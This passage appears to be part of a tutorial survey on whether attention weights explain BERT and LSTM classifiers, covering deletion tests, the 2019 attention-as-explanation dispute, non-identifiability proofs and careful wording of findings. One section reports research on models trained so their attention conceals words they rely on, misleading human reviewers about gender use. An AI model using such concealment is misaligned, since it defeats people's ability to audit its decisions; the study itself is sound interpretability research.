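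Methods that use the class score also beat those that use attention alone in most deletion tests. The ranking among methods that use the class score is much less certain. On SST-2, attention times gradient did slightly better than raw attention in Qiang and colleagues' test but far worse than random in Han and colleagues' test. Both tests used BERT-base and the same kind of measure, so the difference probably comes from the implementation.

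AttCAT's rank among the methods depends on the measure. On SST-2, it did much better than raw attention in Han and colleagues' deletion test but worse in Mihaila's comparison with human-marked words, where it scored .280 against .258 for random selection. Mihaila selected the top three tokens of each text and counted how many of them people had marked, while Han and colleagues averaged over removals of up to 90% of the text. AttCAT may have found words that BERT relied on but people didn't mark, or it may rank the whole text well but put the wrong words in the top three. A deletion test on only the top three tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

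## What a trace can and cannot be said to explain

Someone who traces the review of Johanson's film might report that BERT classified it as negative because of "not". This could mean that information about "not" could reach the final [CLS] state, that it did reach it, or that the prediction depended on it. These claims need different evidence, and attention weights alone support only part of what people usually want to claim.

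### Route, contribution and dependence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **Information could move from "not" to [CLS]** | The model's architecture and its attention mask |
| **Information did move** | A measure of what each position added to the next hidden state |
| **The prediction depended on "not"** | A new run of the model with the word changed |

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every token in every text has a route to BERT's final [CLS] state. We therefore learn almost nothing from the claim that information could move from a token to that state.

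A large attention weight is only partial evidence that information moved, because the vector it multiplies may be close to zero. Methods that measure the vectors or follow them through the layers give better evidence, though the classifier may not use the information that reaches [CLS].

Showing that a prediction depends on a word requires an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about models into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactual, and warns that researchers often describe associations in causal language. Attention weights recorded during an ordinary run are observations, even when multiplied across layers. Masking "not" and running the model again supports a causal claim about this prediction, but may not reveal the mechanism, since "not" could count as a negative word by itself or reverse the effect of "good".

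### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then combines its hidden states into one vector for the classifier.

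Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after leaving out one word. On SST, the average rank correlation was between .33 and .40 for both measures. On a task of telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball, it was between .05 and .14. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients on SST rose to .69. They suspected that the recurrent network was mixing information from different words before attention was applied.

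They then kept the trained model's hidden states and replaced only the attention weights. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than .01. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the output was .01 with either. The search succeeded for many texts. Hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words are enough to identify the condition.

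In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested how many attention weights they had to remove before a model changed its decision. They set weights to zero, highest first, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. In a recurrent model whose last attention layer mixes sentences, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same both when they removed the highest weight and when they removed a random one. In every model with an encoder, removing weights in order of gradient changed the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of attention did. Attention matched or beat gradients only in models without an encoder, where each state still represents a single word.

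Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their experiment with replaced attention weights. A trained model computes its weights from its hidden states, so weights inserted by hand for one text don't come from any model. They also argued that attention provides one explanation, not the only possible one, so finding a second set of weights doesn't refute the first.

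Their own tests used the same kind of LSTM. They first forced all the weights to be equal, to see whether the task needed attention at all. Next they trained a second model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. Finally, they used the weights from each model to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores for the positive class:

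| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM, learned weights** | .775 | .938 | .831 | .902 |
| **LSTM, equal weights** | .706 | .899 | .822 | .879 |
| **Simple network, learned weights** | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| **Simple network, equal weights** | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| **Simple network, imitator's weights** | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

On SST, equal weights did nearly as well as learned ones, so replacing the weights there unsurprisingly changed little. The imitators matched the originals' F1 scores with quite different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should make anyone looking for one true explanation cautious. But on three of the four datasets, the simple network did well with the learned weights and poorly with the imitators' weights. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. This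 doesn't show that the original model depended on those words, because a different network benefited from the weights.

The result also depends on the set-up. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an imitator which has to copy every prediction, including the mistakes, will tend towards similar attention, so the test may understate how much attention can vary. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the same method failed to produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

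### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, extended the dispute to BERT-base. They trained models whose [CLS] position gave almost no attention to words that the task needed. The attention figures below are averages over the heads, in percent:

| Task and needed words | Accuracy without the words | Normal model: accuracy | Normal model: attention | Hiding model: accuracy | Hiding model: attention |
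|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician or surgeon: gender words** | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | < .001 |
| **Gender of a person: pronouns** | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | < .001 |
| **Sentiment: the review itself** | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | < .001 |
| **University admission: rank and percentile** | 68.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 75.2 | < .01 |

The sentiment task is the clearest case. Each text joined a sentence from a film review to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, so only the review sentence indicated the label. BERT still classified 90.6% of the texts correctly with almost no attention on the review sentence.

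Pruthi and colleagues modified BERT by blocking attention between the needed words and the other words, so that the other words' states could not pick up the information. They worked out how some simpler models still used the needed words despite their low attention weights, but not how BERT did. In one of the simpler models, the vectors of the needed words grew longer, and multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector would help reveal this.

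Ordinary training does not reward BERT for giving low attention to words it uses, so its attention weights need not be this misleading. But the result shows that low attention is not proof that a model ignores something, especially if the company under investigation trained the model and supplied the attention map.

### What carries over to BERT

Of these four papers, only Pruthi and colleagues' tested BERT. Serrano and Smith say explicitly that multi-head attention and self-attention could behave differently.

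The last layer's [CLS] attention row is the closest counterpart in BERT to the LSTM's attention layer. Both mix hidden states into the vector that the classifier uses. Replacing attention weights in lower layers is a different experiment, because a change in layer 3 alters the states from which layer 4 computes its weights.

Rollout scores were also almost uncorrelated with the effects of single-token masking in You and colleagues' tests on BERT-base, which fits the explanation that mixing causes the weak correlations.

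Wiegreffe and Pinter's check with equal weights would also be easy to adapt by replacing the last layer's [CLS] row with equal weights in every head and measuring accuracy. If accuracy hardly falls, the pattern in that row can't matter much for the task, and a heatmap of it explains little.

Seven years later, the critics' view is standard. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes raw attention maps as unreliable causal explanations, but notes that people still use them widely for debugging. This use is reasonable because a trace can suggest which words to mask.

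### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues prove that different weights can give exactly the same output, without any search. Write $A$ for a head's attention matrix and $T$ for the table of its transformed value vectors, with one row per token. The head's output is $AT$. Each row of $T$ has 768 numbers, but the head computed it from a value of only 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows can be independent of one another. If a text has $n$ tokens and $n$ is greater than 64, there are at least $n - 64$ independent directions $\tilde a$ with

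$$\tilde a\, T = 0$$

Adding any of these to a row of weights leaves the output unchanged. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the numbers in $\tilde a$ have to sum to 0, which removes at most one direction and leaves at least

$$n - 64 - 1$$

That is 63 independent directions of change at 128 tokens and 447 at 512. The weights must also stay positive, but this only limits the size of the change. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change is always possible, though it may have to be tiny when one token has nearly all the weight.

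A head with one dimension instead of 64 shows the effect with three tokens. Let their values be 0, 2 and −1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | .40 | .40 | .20 | .6 |
| **Alternative weights** | .10 | .50 | .40 | .6 |
| **Effective attention** | 0 | .24 | −.12 | .6 |
| **Efficient attention** | .31 | .43 | .26 | .6 |

Token 1 shares the highest weight in the first row and has the lowest in the second, but this difference does not affect the model's later layers.

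This problem mostly affects longer texts. Johanson's review has eleven tokens, far below the limit, and SST sentences average 19. IMDB reviews are longer, averaging 179 tokens.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts from each row of weights the part that $T$ cancels. Rows that produce the same output then have the same effective attention. The resulting weights don't have to sum to 1 and can be negative, as for token 3. On the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, effective and raw attention were identical below 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer. Effective attention lacked the large peak on [SEP] in BERT's middle layers and the peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12.

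That supports the view that much of this attention has no effect. But effective attention cannot replace measuring vector length, because in a short text it normally equals raw attention. [SEP] then keeps its large weight even if its value vector is nearly zero.

### Whether the model could have computed those weights

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) reply in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof does not account for how the weights are computed. A head computes its scores from queries and keys of 64 numbers each, so the matrix of scores before the softmax has at most 64 independent rows. The scores needed to produce an alternative attention matrix are the logarithms of its weights, with any constant added to each row. If those scores have more than 64 independent rows, no queries and keys of that size can produce them.

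Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on a one-layer encoder trained on IMDB reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 alternative attention matrices that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. The head could not have computed any of them, because each required scores with as many independent rows as the review had tokens. Random construction can miss rare alternatives, however. Bhardwaj and colleagues claim only that the weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, not that they are unique.

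Counting dimensions supports the same conclusion for the last layer's [CLS] row. The [CLS] query has 64 numbers, and so does the head's output before $W^O$. If the keys and values are held fixed, even a small change to the query will usually change the output. At 128 tokens, the weights can change in 63 directions without changing the output, but most of these directions therefore lead to weights that this BERT could not have given this text. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights inserted by hand. It weakens non-uniqueness as an argument against attention, but it doesn't make the weights evidence of dependence.

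Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose an encoder with value vectors of 512 numbers. In their measurements, its attention weights stayed unique up to about 380 tokens, and it classified about as well as the standard design on ten datasets. Using it requires training a new model, so it doesn't help with an existing BERT.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, offer a second remedy, efficient attention. It removes only those directions that leave both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged, so each row still sums to 1. But the resulting weights can be negative, contrary to what Naim and Asher say, so a row is not always a proper set of attention weights. With the values 0, 2 and −1 again, the weights .02, .96 and .02 become .22, .89 and −.11.

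A more basic problem is that token 1 in the table has an efficient attention of .31, even though its value is zero and it adds nothing to the output. Efficient attention picks out a unique row from the many that give the same output, but that row is not necessarily informative. In Naim and Asher's experiments, which used Wiegreffe and Pinter's type of model rather than BERT, predictions hardly changed when efficient attention replaced the original weights, as the algebra guarantees.

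### Weights taken as given

A trace through attention weights treats those weights as fixed, so it can miss a word whose main effect is to change where other positions attend. The resulting error can be large.

Suppose [CLS] gives "good" a weight of .6 when "not" is absent. When "not" is present, the weight on "good" drops to .1, "not" gets .02, and [SEP] takes the rest. Let a full "good" vector lower the negative score by 1, a full "not" vector raise it by 2, and [SEP] have no effect:

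| | Weight on "good" | Weight on "not" | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without "not"** | .60 | – | −.60 |
| **With "not"** | .10 | .02 | −.06 |

Adding "not" raises the score by .54, of which only .04 comes through its own value vector and .50 comes from moving attention away from "good". An attention trace of the complete text gives "good" five times the weight of "not". Neither correcting for vector length nor using DecompX helps.

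Masking the word captures both effects. Gradients that run through the queries and keys can also capture them, at least for small changes. Jain and Wallace deliberately blocked this path, so their gradients also treated the attention weights as fixed. When they left out a word instead, the weights could change, but the results agreed with attention about as poorly as the gradients did.

It is less clear how much this omission matters in a real BERT. CP-LRP also holds the attention weights fixed, yet its results agreed with those of single-token masking at least as well as AttnLRP's did, and AttnLRP does not hold them fixed.

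### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the 2019 dispute was about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers require only a plausible account of a decision, one that makes sense to people. Other possible accounts don't count against an explanation with that aim, but researchers have to test it on people. If the aim is a faithful account of what the model used, tests on people can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

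Bhan and colleagues' experiment with CLS-A, the averaged last-layer [CLS] row of DistilBERT, belongs to the first kind. People were significantly faster with CLS-A shading than with random shading when judging reviews and when telling action from drama, but not when telling horror from comedy. To make LIME and SHAP comparable with attention, the researchers set all their negative scores to zero, so participants did not see which words counted against the label. CLS-A helped most when the classifier was confident, though those texts may also be easier for people.

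This experiment used only correctly classified texts, which hides an important difference between the two aims. Serrano and Smith note that an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful. Such an explanation may look absurd because the model relied on something that no person would.

Pruthi and colleagues found that attention can seem to explain a prediction while concealing what the model used. They showed three graduate students short biographies with words highlighted by attention, and asked whether gender had influenced the model's choice between "physician" and "surgeon". The models were LSTMs that did use gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of predictions when shown ordinary attention, but none when shown hidden attention. Yet when they rated how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons, hidden attention scored nearly as high as ordinary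 attention, at 2.67 compared with 3.00 out of 4. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

### Wording a finding

Take Johanson's review again, with the invented probabilities from the masking test, and suppose that the last layer's [CLS] row gives "good" the highest average weight. A report could say:

The model gave this review a probability of .92 for the negative class. Replacing "not" with [MASK] lowered this to .12, replacing "good" lowered it to .84, and replacing both lowered it to .55. The prediction therefore depended strongly on "not", especially when "good" was present. In the last layer, [CLS] gave its highest average attention weight to the state at the position of "good", but that state may also contain information from other words. These probabilities are specific to this text and to replacement with [MASK].

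The same results don't support this version:

> The model classified this review as negative because it focused on "good" and understood that "not" reversed its meaning. It ignored the director's name, which received almost no attention.

Explaining a classification with "because it focused on 'good'" treats an attention weight as a cause and a deep hidden state as the word itself. The claim that "not" reverses the meaning of "good" may be right, but the masking results show only that the two words interact. Testing the claim would take more texts, such as ones with "not bad" or with "not" before a neutral word.

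The claim about the name needs a separate test. One can mask all the pieces of "Johanson's" together, then try several other names in its place. If the probability stays between .91 and .93, one can report that changing the name moved the prediction by no more than .01. If nobody has rerun the model, the report should give the attention weight and the position, and leave out "because".
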